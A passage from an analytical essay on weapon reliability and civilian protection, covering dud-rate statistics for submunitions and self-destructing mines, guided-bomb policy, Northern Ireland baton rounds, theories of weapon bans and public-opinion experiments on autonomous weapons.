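If submunitions fail at a true rate of *p*, the chance that *n* tests produce no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, a manufacturer needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent. For a rate of 1 per cent, that takes at least 299 tests without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a close estimate, in this case 300.

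Each dud raises the number of tests the manufacturer needs, to 473 with one dud and 773 with three. In a trial of 10,000, it can have no more than 83 duds. Norway's 104 duds in 9,408 tests therefore fell well short of proving a rate below 1 per cent. Even the result with the weaker charge, 58 duds in 6,272, could easily have come from a submunition with a true rate of 1 per cent.

Testing 300 M85 submunitions means firing seven shells, but testing 300 sensor-fuzed submunitions that come two to a shell means firing 150 much more expensive ones. The weapons that the cluster munition treaty allows are thus among the hardest to test for reliability, and King and colleagues thought the cost would be prohibitive.

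### The Pentagon's "6 in 1 million"

Soldiers usually set the timer on American mines that expire to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the battery runs out within 120 days. The Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* (January 2020) gives the chance that a mine will still be active after a set period as 6 in 1 million, but does not explain the calculation. To demonstrate that rate directly, testers would have to lay about 500,000 mines (3 ÷ 0.000006) and find none still active.

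The public test record is much smaller. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the Pentagon's mine programme office reported testing almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years without leaving a live one. That result easily satisfies the 1996 protocol's limit of one live mine in 1,000 after 120 days, but alone it can show only that the failure rate is below about 45 in a million, more than seven times the Pentagon's figure. The department may have run more tests between 2002 and 2020, but it cited none in the statement.

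The figure of six failures in a million may have come from only one part of the mine. The programme office gave the timer a reliability of 99.99 per cent and the battery shut-off "99.999(+)" per cent. Six failures in a million is a reliability of 99.9994 per cent, which fits the battery figure. Multiplying the two mechanisms' failure rates would give less than one in a billion.

Engineers can claim very low failure rates without enormous trials by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. If a timer and a battery shut-off each fail in one mine in 1,000, and the faults are unrelated, both fail in one mine in a million. Testers can check each part with about 3,000 tests without a failure.

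A rare fault could also affect both parts, perhaps by stopping the timer and slowing the drain on the battery. If it occurred in one mine in 10,000, it would leave 100 live mines in every million, and the total would rise from 1 to about 101. Tests of the separate parts could easily miss such a fault. Testers would need about 30,000 tests of complete mines, with no failures, to show that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. The Pentagon's 67,000 tests are therefore valuable evidence against a shared fault of this kind, at least in new mines on a proving ground.

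The American mine is better protected against shared faults than the M85 because its last safeguard only requires its battery to go flat. A broken circuit might stop a mine from destroying itself, but would probably also stop it from sensing a victim.

### What the clearance company found in Kuwait

American forces reported using 117,634 landmines in the 1991 Gulf War, all of them self-destructing and nearly all of them Gators dropped by aircraft. Kuwait later hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. Its staff, who included about 150 retired US military bomb disposal experts, reported finding 1,977 American mines that had failed to self-destruct.

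In its discussion of Kuwait, GAO described a "substantial inconsistency" between the Pentagon's reliability figure for these mines and the company's count. It did not examine the evidence behind that count or claim to have measured a failure rate. FCNL, the Quaker lobby group, nevertheless tells readers that GAO found the mines had failed "at a rate 150x higher" than the Pentagon reported. FCNL's arithmetic is roughly right, since about 12 mines should have remained at the Pentagon's rate of one failure in 10,000, and the company counted 1,977, about 165 times as many.

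The Pentagon objected, with reason, that the company had misidentified some munitions. The company listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, but American forces said they had fired only 432 of them. Excluding that type still leaves 1,231 mines, more than 100 times the number expected. The Pentagon offered no data of its own. Its mine programme manager had visited the clearance operation and thought its methods and records thorough and accurate.

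Pentagon specialists suggested to GAO that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, but that alone cannot explain the gap. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, leaving 1,977 duds would have taken nearly 20 million mines. That is more than the entire American stockpile in 1990, and forces in the region had only about 2.2 million.

A better explanation may be that many of the mines never armed. In Gator tests that GAO reviewed, 3 per cent of anti-tank mines and 5 per cent of antipersonnel mines that survived landing did not arm. At those rates, the Gators used in the war would have left about 4,000 unarmed mines. If the proving-ground tests counted only mines that had armed, the Pentagon's record and the company's count could both be correct.

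The company's staff nevertheless treated the mines as dangerous. Some described what they thought were Gators exploding with no apparent trigger, possibly because of the heat, more than a year after the war, when the batteries should have run out long before. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines, but they listed 46 casualties from unidentified mines.

The count in Kuwait is therefore good evidence against the claim that only one mine in 10,000 fails to destroy itself. The Army's own documents also report higher failure rates. Its 1998 field manual stated that 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and an Army study in 2000 found dud rates above 7 per cent for one version of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine and above 10 per cent for another. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, though testers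 classed only one as a hazardous dud.

The company's count is much weaker evidence on the 6-in-a-million claim, which concerns mines that can still detect a victim after their battery should have died. It also does not show that the mines would have broken the 1996 protocol's limit, which allows 10 per cent to fail to self-destruct. The 1,977 mines were 1.7 per cent of those used, although mines in the other six sectors and in Iraq would raise that share. But a mine that has failed to explode still contains its explosive, and someone has to find and destroy it.

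In 2020 Victorino Mercado, the official presenting the Pentagon's new landmine policy, applied its failure rate of 6 in 1 million to Gator mines, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. An article on DefenceTalk described current mines as "a significant departure" from those of the Gulf War. But the Pentagon had told GAO that all its self-destructing mines had shared the same basic design since 1970.

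The stock has also aged since it was tested. The United States last made antipersonnel mines in 1997, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, so the newest are almost thirty years old. The Pentagon had finished its 67,000 tests by 2002, when those mines were at most five years old. A battery that weakens in storage could leave a mine unable either to destroy itself or to detect anyone, which would add to the duds in the ground but not to the number of active mines.

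## Accuracy: guided bombs and police baton rounds

Timers and batteries protect people from weapons that failed to explode. When a weapon works as intended, the safety of people nearby depends on where it lands and how much force it delivers. Between 1990 and 2005, air forces and the British police bought more accurate weapons, while campaigners publicised the deaths that the older ones caused.

### Guided bombs from 1991 to 2003

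A laser-guided bomb steers towards the reflection of a laser beam that someone keeps pointed at the target. A satellite-guided bomb steers to a set of coordinates. Both became much more common in American and British air campaigns after 1991.

| Air campaign | Guided share of munitions |
| --- | --- |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 7–9% |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 35% |
| Afghanistan, from 2001 | About 50% |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 66% (US), up to 85% (Britain) |

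The figures for Kosovo and Afghanistan come from StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2003), which puts the 1991 share at 7 per cent. FFI's *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, a Norwegian defence research study, gives 7 to 8 per cent for 1991, and Air Force Magazine (2000) gives 9. The figures for 2003 come from Defense Update's *Precision Strike Weapons* and deserve some caution, because the same article puts the American share in 1991 at around 30 per cent, far above the other estimates.

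The number of guided weapons hardly changed. American forces used about 17,000 in the 43 days of the 1991 war and nearly 18,000 in the first 30 days of the 2003 war. The guided share rose because they dropped far fewer unguided bombs. Going by the percentages above, the total number of munitions fell from roughly 200,000 to about 27,000. That reduction may have mattered as much to people living near a target as the guidance did.

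Air forces had strong reasons of their own to make the change. According to Air Force Magazine, laser-guided bombs made up 4.3 per cent of the munitions used in 1991 and did 75 per cent of the damage to Iraqi forces and infrastructure. On average, each did more than 60 times as much damage as one of the other munitions. But only specially equipped aircraft could use them, and they did not work through heavy cloud or smoke.

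Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision* reports that Air Force leaders decided before the Gulf War ended that they needed a weapon that was accurate in any weather. The result was the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. Human Rights Watch published its study of civilian deaths in the war later in 1991, so it cannot have prompted that decision. After the attacks of September 2001, the manufacturer raised production from 750 to 2,000 kits a month.

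Public concern about civilian deaths may still have increased demand for guided bombs, since NATO governments would have found it hard to bomb Belgrade in 1999 with unguided weapons. But the military case was enough to explain the purchases.

### What investigations changed

An accurate bomb will still hit the wrong building if the target's location is wrong. In its 2003 study of the invasion of Iraq, Human Rights Watch examined 50 American air strikes aimed at Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. American forces had located many of the leaders by tracking their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. The bombs landed where the crews aimed them, and dozens of civilians died.

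Militaries try to limit such deaths by estimating before a strike how many civilians it is likely to kill. During the invasion, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. But these estimates need time and good information. In 2008 Human Rights Watch reported that American and NATO airstrikes in Afghanistan had killed at least 116 civilians in 2006 and 321 in 2007. Most died in strikes that troops under fire had called in at short notice, with little time to find out who was in a building, and few died in planned strikes.

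The main response was to restrict the use of air strikes. In July 2009 Stanley McChrystal, the American general commanding NATO forces in Afghanistan, allowed air attacks on houses only under narrow conditions. By the United Nations' count, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, although many more foreign troops were fighting there by 2010. Pilots used much the same bombs throughout, so better accuracy is unlikely to explain the fall.

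Campaigners deserve only part of the credit. McChrystal mainly argued that NATO would lose the war if it lost Afghans' support, and President Hamid Karzai protested loudly after each major incident. But Human Rights Watch helped establish which kind of strike was killing people, and the new rules addressed that kind.

In a few cases, officials have attributed the use of a smaller warhead to concern about civilian deaths. In 2007 NATO's secretary general said the alliance would use smaller bombs in Afghanistan to reduce such deaths, though this meant choosing different bombs rather than designing new ones. In 2019 American officials told reporters about a version of the Hellfire missile that carries blades instead of an explosive warhead, so that it can kill one person and spare those nearby. They attributed its development to President Obama's emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths. This is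 the clearest example of such concern changing the design of an air weapon, but the missile is suited only to killing individuals, and the military also wanted it because the people it targeted had learned to stay close to civilians.

### The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons

The largest campaign on this subject asked for limits on use. A coalition of NGOs formed in 2011 to oppose bombing and shelling in towns. In November 2022, more than 80 governments, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration in Dublin, promising to restrict or, "as appropriate", refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas when they expect this to harm civilians.

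The declaration is not legally binding. It lists a weapon's accuracy, its explosive power and the number of munitions fired among the factors that affect the risk, but sets no limits on them. An army can comply by firing fewer shells into a town, without changing the shells themselves.

### The American plan to reduce civilian harm

The United States' own policy went further than the declaration. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan required deeper planning before an attack, such as mapping in real time where civilians were. Staff in the regional commands advised on strikes and sometimes argued against them. A new centre trained officers and collected data on civilian harm.

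The Intercept (2025) attributes the Pentagon's growing effort to years of damning investigations by journalists, NGOs, government-backed think tanks and the military itself. But the nine studies that the DoD Inspector General (2026) cites as the foundation of the plan all came from military and Pentagon offices or from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon. Outside investigators probably did more to make the Pentagon face the problem than to choose the remedies.

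The DoD Inspector General reported that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then gave his senior commanders three options for cutting the programme, the mildest of which was to lose 65 per cent of the staff. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose that option and two refused all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the "risk of target misidentification". Staff numbers nevertheless fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it kept one.

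Hegseth did this without formally cancelling the plan. The DoD Inspector General noted that, as of April 2026, he had announced no decision, but the department had stopped funding the programme's new database and holding its steering committee meetings. Congress had required by law both a policy on civilian casualties and the centre. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own policy, which meets the first requirement. A procedure that depends on staff can lapse when they leave, even if the rule remains in force.

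Many civilians died in American strikes after the cuts began. An air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes, and wounded 243. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's count for the year left out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the Pentagon's investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence.

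Current and former officials told Allam that the plan would almost certainly have reduced the number of deaths. Many of them had presumably worked on such policies, so they are not neutral. Nobody can say whether a full staff would have noticed the error at Minab, but checking who is in a building was part of the staff's job, and a more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff. One defense official told ProPublica, in a report that Defense One carried, that the programme would be "dead" without the commanders. The commanders defended it mainly because it made their strikes more effective.

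Other governments have continued the work. On 10 and 11 September 2026, NATO hosted a meeting on reducing civilian harm with the Netherlands and Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO confronts rising risks to civilians as wartime infrastructure crises escalate* (2026). Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States had co-founded the group that met but sent no delegation. The Dutch had learned about accurate bombing from their own disaster in 2015, when one of their aircraft struck a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and explosives stored there or nearby blew up and killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn of Dutch responsibility until 2019, according to Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026).

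### Plastic bullets in Northern Ireland

The British government redesigned the baton round after public pressure, though this was a weapon for use against its own citizens. A baton round is a blunt projectile that police or soldiers fire at rioters to stop them without killing them. The army brought rubber rounds to Northern Ireland in 1970. They tumbled in flight and ricocheted unpredictably, according to Rights & Security International's *2005 Report on Plastic Bullets* (2005), and harder plastic rounds replaced them. Between 1972 and 1989 the two types killed 17 people, many of them children. Relatives of the dead and people with severe injuries campaigned for a ban.

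The government improved the baton round's accuracy first. In 1997 it began a £1.65 million programme that produced the L21A1 round, which police and soldiers began using in June 2001. The Defence Scientific Advisory Council assumed that a more accurate round would hit fewer heads and fewer bystanders. But the designers had made the round lighter, faster and stiffer to gain that accuracy. According to Anthony G. Williams, who writes about ammunition, the council's tests suggested that the new round could be slightly more dangerous than the old one if it hit someone's head.

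The numbers needed to judge whether such a trade is worthwhile are hard to obtain. Suppose the old round hit a head once in 100 shots and the new one once in 200, but a head strike from the new round was 20 per cent more likely to kill. The risk of death from a head strike would fall by 40 per cent per shot (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). The total risk would fall by less if officers fired more often because they trusted the round. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, ministers had presented the L21A1 as less lethal because it was more accurate. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission (2003) was not persuaded and published a review by the Omega Foundation, an independent research group, which found "much to be concerned about".

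By then the government was working on a replacement. In September 1999 the Patten commission, set up under the 1998 peace agreement to reform policing, recommended an "immediate and substantial" investment in a less lethal alternative. Its members wanted to end the use of baton rounds at once, but feared that without them police would resort to live bullets sooner. RUSI's *Applying less-lethal weapons in UK security* traces the resulting review of police weapons to concern about the effects of plastic bullets in Northern Ireland.

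### A round that crumples

A steering group of officials, police and scientists published its findings as its work progressed. One of its reports, *Patten Report Recommendations 69 and 70 Relating to Public Order Equipment* (Northern Ireland Office, 2002), concluded that no commercial product was good enough. Testers had fired 1,410 "sock rounds", small fabric bags of shot, and 1,370 L21A1 baton rounds for comparison. The sock rounds spread more widely at every range. Scientists also fired sock rounds at the shoulder blades of cattle, part of which behaves much like a human skull, and predicted a similar risk of fracture at very short range.

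The group therefore commissioned a government laboratory to design a new round. The research requirement covered both accuracy and injury:

- From a fixed mount at 40 metres, 95 per cent of shots had to hit a target 400 mm wide and 600 mm high. For trained officers in protective clothing, the figure was 85 per cent.
- The round had to do less harm than the L21A1 if it struck a head.
- It could not introduce any new way of injuring people.

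Borrowing from car design, the engineers proposed a nose that would collapse against something hard, such as a skull, but not against the softer lower body, where officers aim. The finished round, the Attenuating Energy Projectile (AEP), entered service in June 2005. Williams reports that it has the same weight and muzzle speed as the L21A1. At 98 grams and 72 metres per second, both carry about 250 joules. But the AEP's hollow nose deforms against bone, which lengthens the impact and lowers the peak force by a third to a half. If the force rises and falls in the same pattern, halving the peak doubles the time the round takes to stop.

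The case for crediting outside pressure is strong. The Northern Ireland Office wrote that the research answered Patten's recommendation, and the requirement specifically mentioned head injuries. Campaigners had less influence on the design. Amnesty International, two other human rights groups and an academic commented in writing on the steering group's earlier report, but none proposed an alternative round. Independent medical advisers had more direct influence. Their 2001 evaluation of the L21A1 recommended the research, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004). The Omega review came too late to have started the project.

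There is less evidence that the AEP has saved lives. No baton round has killed anyone in Northern Ireland since 1989, so the absence of deaths since 2005 doesn't show that the AEP is less deadly than the L21A1. International comparisons don't help much either. *Penetrating injury to the chest by an attenuated energy projectile* cites a death rate of about one per 4,000 plastic bullets fired and one per 18,000 rubber ones, even though doctors generally consider plastic bullets less dangerous. It warns that the figures mix many different projectiles. The article also describes a patient whose chest was pierced by an attenuated energy projectile. A softer nose may do little to prevent this injury if the round strikes between the ribs. But the term covers several kinds of ammunition, so the case may not involve the British round.

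### Why the police weapon was easier to change

The British government was answerable to the people its baton rounds hit. They could vote, sue and lobby their representatives, and the peace settlement depended partly on persuading Catholics to trust the police. The chief constable had to report every firing to an independent ombudsman, who investigated it. Investigators in Lebanon had no such record and had to work out from scraps of metal how many submunitions Israel had fired.

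The police also gave up very little, because the AEP fits the same gun and delivers the same energy to the lower body. The US Army, by contrast, believed that losing Spider's autonomous mode would leave it exposed to jamming. The steering group estimated that the remaining research on the new round would cost only about £2 million, and the government laboratory could write the specification without having to persuade a manufacturer. Its engineers had a clear problem to solve, because they could measure the force of a blow to the head on a test rig, which is easier than measuring whether a weapon would recognise a civilian.

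Medical oversight has also continued since the original controversy. The College of Policing's *Latest changes* records that police have since adopted a second and then a third version of the AEP, and that a medical committee still issues statements on it. The campaigners who wanted baton rounds banned did not succeed, and the weapon's role has grown. The 2002 requirement described the AEP as an option against armed or violent individuals as well as in riots, and police in England and Wales now use it too.

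## Comparative studies and opinion experiments

Britain gave its police a softer baton round, the US Army removed Spider's autonomous mode, and Norway gave up a submunition that its army had long vouched for. Political scientists who compare campaigns against weapons have mostly tried to explain the treaties and said little about engineering. But any theory of why governments give up weapons also implies something about how weapons change, and the record on mines, submunitions, lasers and baton rounds is detailed enough to test those implications.

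### How a weapon becomes unacceptable

Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argued that landmine campaigners had taught governments to see their security interests differently. He considered the campaign a hard case because scholars usually assumed that states worked out those interests themselves. One method he described was grafting, or attaching a new prohibition to an old one. Campaigners likened mines to chemical weapons, which most governments already considered unusable. The ICRC did much the same in 1994, when it put gassed soldiers on the cover of its brochure about blinding lasers. A government that accepts the comparison between mines and chemical weapons has little interest in making mines safer.

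In an article published the same year, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such a view spreads, drawing mainly on women's suffrage and the laws of war. A few committed people persuade a first group of governments. Once about a third of states have accepted the rule, others join quickly, often because they care what their peers think of them. Eventually officials follow the rule without thinking about it. The mine ban fits this pattern. About 60 governments supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

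Both studies relied on causes that had succeeded. Charli Carpenter asked why some causes attract attention and others do not, using the campaign against autonomous weapons as one example in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In her account, a few leading organisations, above all Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, decide which causes prosper. Smaller groups worried about depleted uranium ammunition, but the leading organisations mostly ignored it, and no treaty talks followed. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, when Human Rights Watch took up autonomous weapons, it also clarified the debate, in which they had until then been confused with remotely piloted drones.

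Carpenter's work also gives reason to be cautious about the evidence. Influential campaigners chose to oppose mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and won treaties on all three, so anyone who judges the power of campaigns from those cases will overrate it.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons. He listed uncertainty about policy, a chance to redefine the issue, ample resources and strategic partnerships among the key factors in success. The dispute over the M85 submunition had all of these. Nobody knew the submunition's true dud rate, and Norway supplied money and diplomatic backing.

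A more sceptical explanation is that governments ban only weapons they no longer need. Petrova (2010), in *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility*, answered that campaigners can change how useful a weapon seems by publicising the harm it does and questioning its military value. Her later article, *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (2018), describes one way to do this, immanent critique, which means judging people by standards they already profess. The researchers in the Lebanon study did this when they held armies to the 1 per cent failure rate they had cited in defence of the M85.

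### Checking the theories against the weapons

If stigma drives the outcome, engineers would stop improving the weapon, because a landmine that expires in 30 days would carry the same stigma as any other landmine. If governments bargain, safer designs would appear where a government wants to keep a weapon and someone outside the ministry can withhold money, votes or approval. The government would then offer the cheapest change that settles the dispute. If military value decides, useful weapons would change little, except for military reasons.

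| Case | What happened | Stigma | Bargaining | Military value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American blinding laser, 1995 | Cancelled | Fits | Does not fit | Poor fit, since the army was about to buy it |
| Mines of Mine Ban Treaty members | Destroyed | Fits | Does not fit | Partly fits, since five members left when they felt threatened |
| American mines since 2004 | Expiry rule kept, limits on use dropped | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |
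| Spider, 2008 | Override removed, weapon kept | Partly fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Cluster munitions of treaty members | M85 scrapped, SMArt 155 kept | Fits the M85 | Fits the SMArt 155 | Partly fits |
| American M30 rocket | Submunitions replaced by a single warhead | Partly fits | Fits | Partly fits |
| British baton round, 2005 | Softer nose | Does not fit | Fits | Fits, since police lost nothing |

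Bargaining explains most of the design changes and why they were modest. The Pentagon kept its 30-day rule for mines, which required it to give up little, but cancelled the 2018 deadline for cluster munitions, which would have emptied its depots. Bargaining does not explain why dozens of governments destroyed weapons they could have kept and improved.

Two of the theories do not explain Spider well. Military value should have protected the override, because the Joint Chiefs had said the weapon would be inadequate without it. Stigma should have led the Army to abandon the whole weapon. But the senators who objected had attached the stigma to victim activation, one of Spider's functions, and the Army avoided it by removing that function. Stigma seems to lead to abandonment when it covers the whole weapon, and to redesign when it covers a part that engineers can remove. The M30 rocket fits this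 pattern, since the Army replaced the submunitions and kept the rocket.

The military-value theory is hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that a weapon an army gave up had not been much use. The war in Ukraine tested it more fairly by making mines and cluster munitions look useful again. All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty border Russia, but so does Norway, which has stayed in both that treaty and the cluster munitions ban. Military need therefore weakened the bans where the threat was greatest, but it did not determine every country's choice there. Most other members have never had to choose between the bans and military need.

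### Whether the landmine model suits autonomy

Campaigners against landmines argued that mines cannot tell a soldier from a child, and improvements in mines were never likely to change that. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer, warns against reusing this argument. If autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they cannot distinguish civilians, they become acceptable once somebody believes that they can. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first instead, arguing that a machine that kills does not understand what it is doing.

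Autonomy is a function that software can add to many weapons, and a drone that chooses its own target may look just like one with a pilot. Unlike mines and blinding lasers, it leaves no characteristic wound for campaigners to photograph. For such reasons Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, favoured a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, which he thought would be difficult but feasible to negotiate. This duty would affect engineers more directly than a ban on a class of weapon, because they would have to build the controls.

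Defenders of the landmine model can fairly answer the point about functions by noting that the Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits a function, victim activation. Congress got rid of Spider's override even though it was software, but the Pentagon had disclosed that mode. A government could hide such a mode far more easily than it could hide a minefield.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons, although it looks closer than others because governments agreed to it before any army had fielded the lasers. Armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons offer large advantages and several armies already own some. The American cancellation shows that armies gave up something in 1995, if not much. But the protocol left range-finders and every other military laser in service, and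 an equally narrow ban on autonomous weapons would let armies keep most of what they want.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, also American law professors, argued against a ban in 2013. They said that autonomy arrives in small steps, so no treaty could draw a clear line through it. They also thought a ban might be wrong, because machines may one day make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers and a ban would stop anyone from finding out. They wanted governments to gradually develop national standards and shared good practice.

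The history of landmines supports part of this argument, since the Mine Ban Treaty ended its members' work on better mines. But the treaty encouraged the United States, which had not signed it, to develop Spider, so a prohibition can redirect research as well as end it. Anderson and Waxman's argument also relies on a future safety record, and Lithuania has already cited self-destruct features as a reason to leave the cluster munition treaty. Their case is stronger for weapons that target missiles and vehicles than for those that target people, and the ICRC's proposal would ban only unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons.

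### What the public objects to

Public opinion has a small place in the law of war. Under the Martens Clause, weapons that no treaty covers remain subject to the "dictates of public conscience", and Human Rights Watch cited the clause in its case against autonomous weapons. For engineers, why people oppose these weapons matters more than how many do, because a better sensor might satisfy people who fear mistakes but not people who think a machine should never decide to kill.

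Carpenter tested the claim about public conscience in 2013 with a survey of 1,000 Americans. About 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reported that opposition crossed party lines and that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference. In Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter added that 26 per cent were at least somewhat in favour, most often because the weapons might protect American troops. Active-duty troops were the most opposed. In a 2018 article, Kevin Young and Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about menacing armed machines were more hostile to real ones.

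Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* found that 61 per cent of 18,795 people opposed the weapons and 22 per cent supported them. Support reached 50 per cent in India but was 24 per cent in the United States. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. These answers suggest that better engineering could satisfy only a minority of opponents. But people's stated reasons are a poor guide to what would change their minds, which experiments can test directly.

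Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) described the first such experiment. He asked some Americans a neutral question and told others that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Of those asked the neutral question, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

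Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons to approve of autonomous weapons but none to disapprove, such as civilian deaths or malfunctioning robots. She compared this to asking people about torture after telling them that it works. Horowitz replied that her own survey had already shown opposition, so the interesting test was whether reasons to approve would reduce it. Both have a point, but Horowitz's treatments concerned military success and the safety of troops, so they could not show whether safer targeting would increase support.

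In *Algorithmic Aversion* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. A commander plans to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can send a drone with a remote pilot or one that picks its own target. One group read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Others read that past operations had shown an equal risk for both drones, or a higher risk for the piloted drone.

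With no information, 7 per cent of participants chose the autonomous drone. Telling them that the two drones carried equal risk doubled the odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who did not), which works out at roughly 13 per cent. Telling them that the piloted drone was modestly riskier multiplied those odds by ten, or roughly 60 per cent choosing the autonomous drone. A much larger safety advantage added little, and that difference could be due to chance.

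Much of the initial aversion therefore came from an assumption that autonomous drones make more errors. When asked to guess, another 300 Americans put the risk of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But at equal risk, nearly nine in ten still preferred the human pilot, although a forced choice between two equal options can make a slight preference look overwhelming. More telling, about a third chose the pilot even after reading that this was much more dangerous for civilians. Some presumably objected on principle, and others may not have believed the figures.

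Appeals to responsibility and dignity moved people less. Telling participants that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference, although 57 per cent of respondents in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans thought legal accountability would be harder with an autonomous drone. In the same survey, 71 per cent saw no difference in human dignity between the two drones. People who scored high on a measure of concern for dignity were more likely to choose the piloted drone, but many of them chose the autonomous one when it was safer. These results count against Rosert and Sauer's advice, at least in the United States. Still, 41 per cent thought death by computer program less ethical, so a moral objection may be more persuasive if campaigners leave out the word "dignity".

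The result seems to hold across countries. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about targeting risk had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

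*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey in which 9,000 people in nine countries rated six military uses of AI. The results suggest a real but narrow objection to machine killing. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention came last in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle rated that system lower, though their principles had almost no bearing on their view of military AI in general. Optimism about AI predicted ratings of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principle did. This is a correlation, and respondents might have judged a weapon used for attack more harshly.

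Sorting people into those who fear errors and those who have moral objections can also mislead. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large American surveys to separate how strongly people held a moral view from what the view was about. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone who believes killing bystanders is wrong may oppose autonomous weapons with complete conviction, but drop the objection if given good evidence that the weapons kill fewer bystanders.

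Engineers can respond even to an objection to machines as such by giving the decision back to a person. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across several studies that people disliked machines making moral choices in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because machines lack a complete mind. People objected even when the decision turned out well, but were more accepting of a machine that only advised. Spider ended up as a weapon that leaves the decision to a person.

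These experiments suggest that an army seeking public consent for autonomous weapons would do better to advertise a low error rate than to promise to hold officers responsible. Participants had no reason to check the error rate because the researchers presented it as fact, but in a real war the figure would come from the army that owns the weapon.

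## Campaigning on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The campaign against autonomous weapons began by asking for a ban. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*. The report estimated that fully autonomous weapons would appear within 20 to 30 years. It argued that they would be unable to tell civilians from soldiers or to weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for unlawful killings. Human Rights Watch asked governments to outlaw their development, production and use. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons.

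### The American directive of 2012

The directive required developers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not define "appropriate" or ban any type of weapon. For a ship's missile-defence gun, an officer's decision to switch it on might be enough.

The engineering requirements were more specific:

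- Testers had to check the hardware and software, and try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon had to stop or ask an operator if it could not finish within the intended time.
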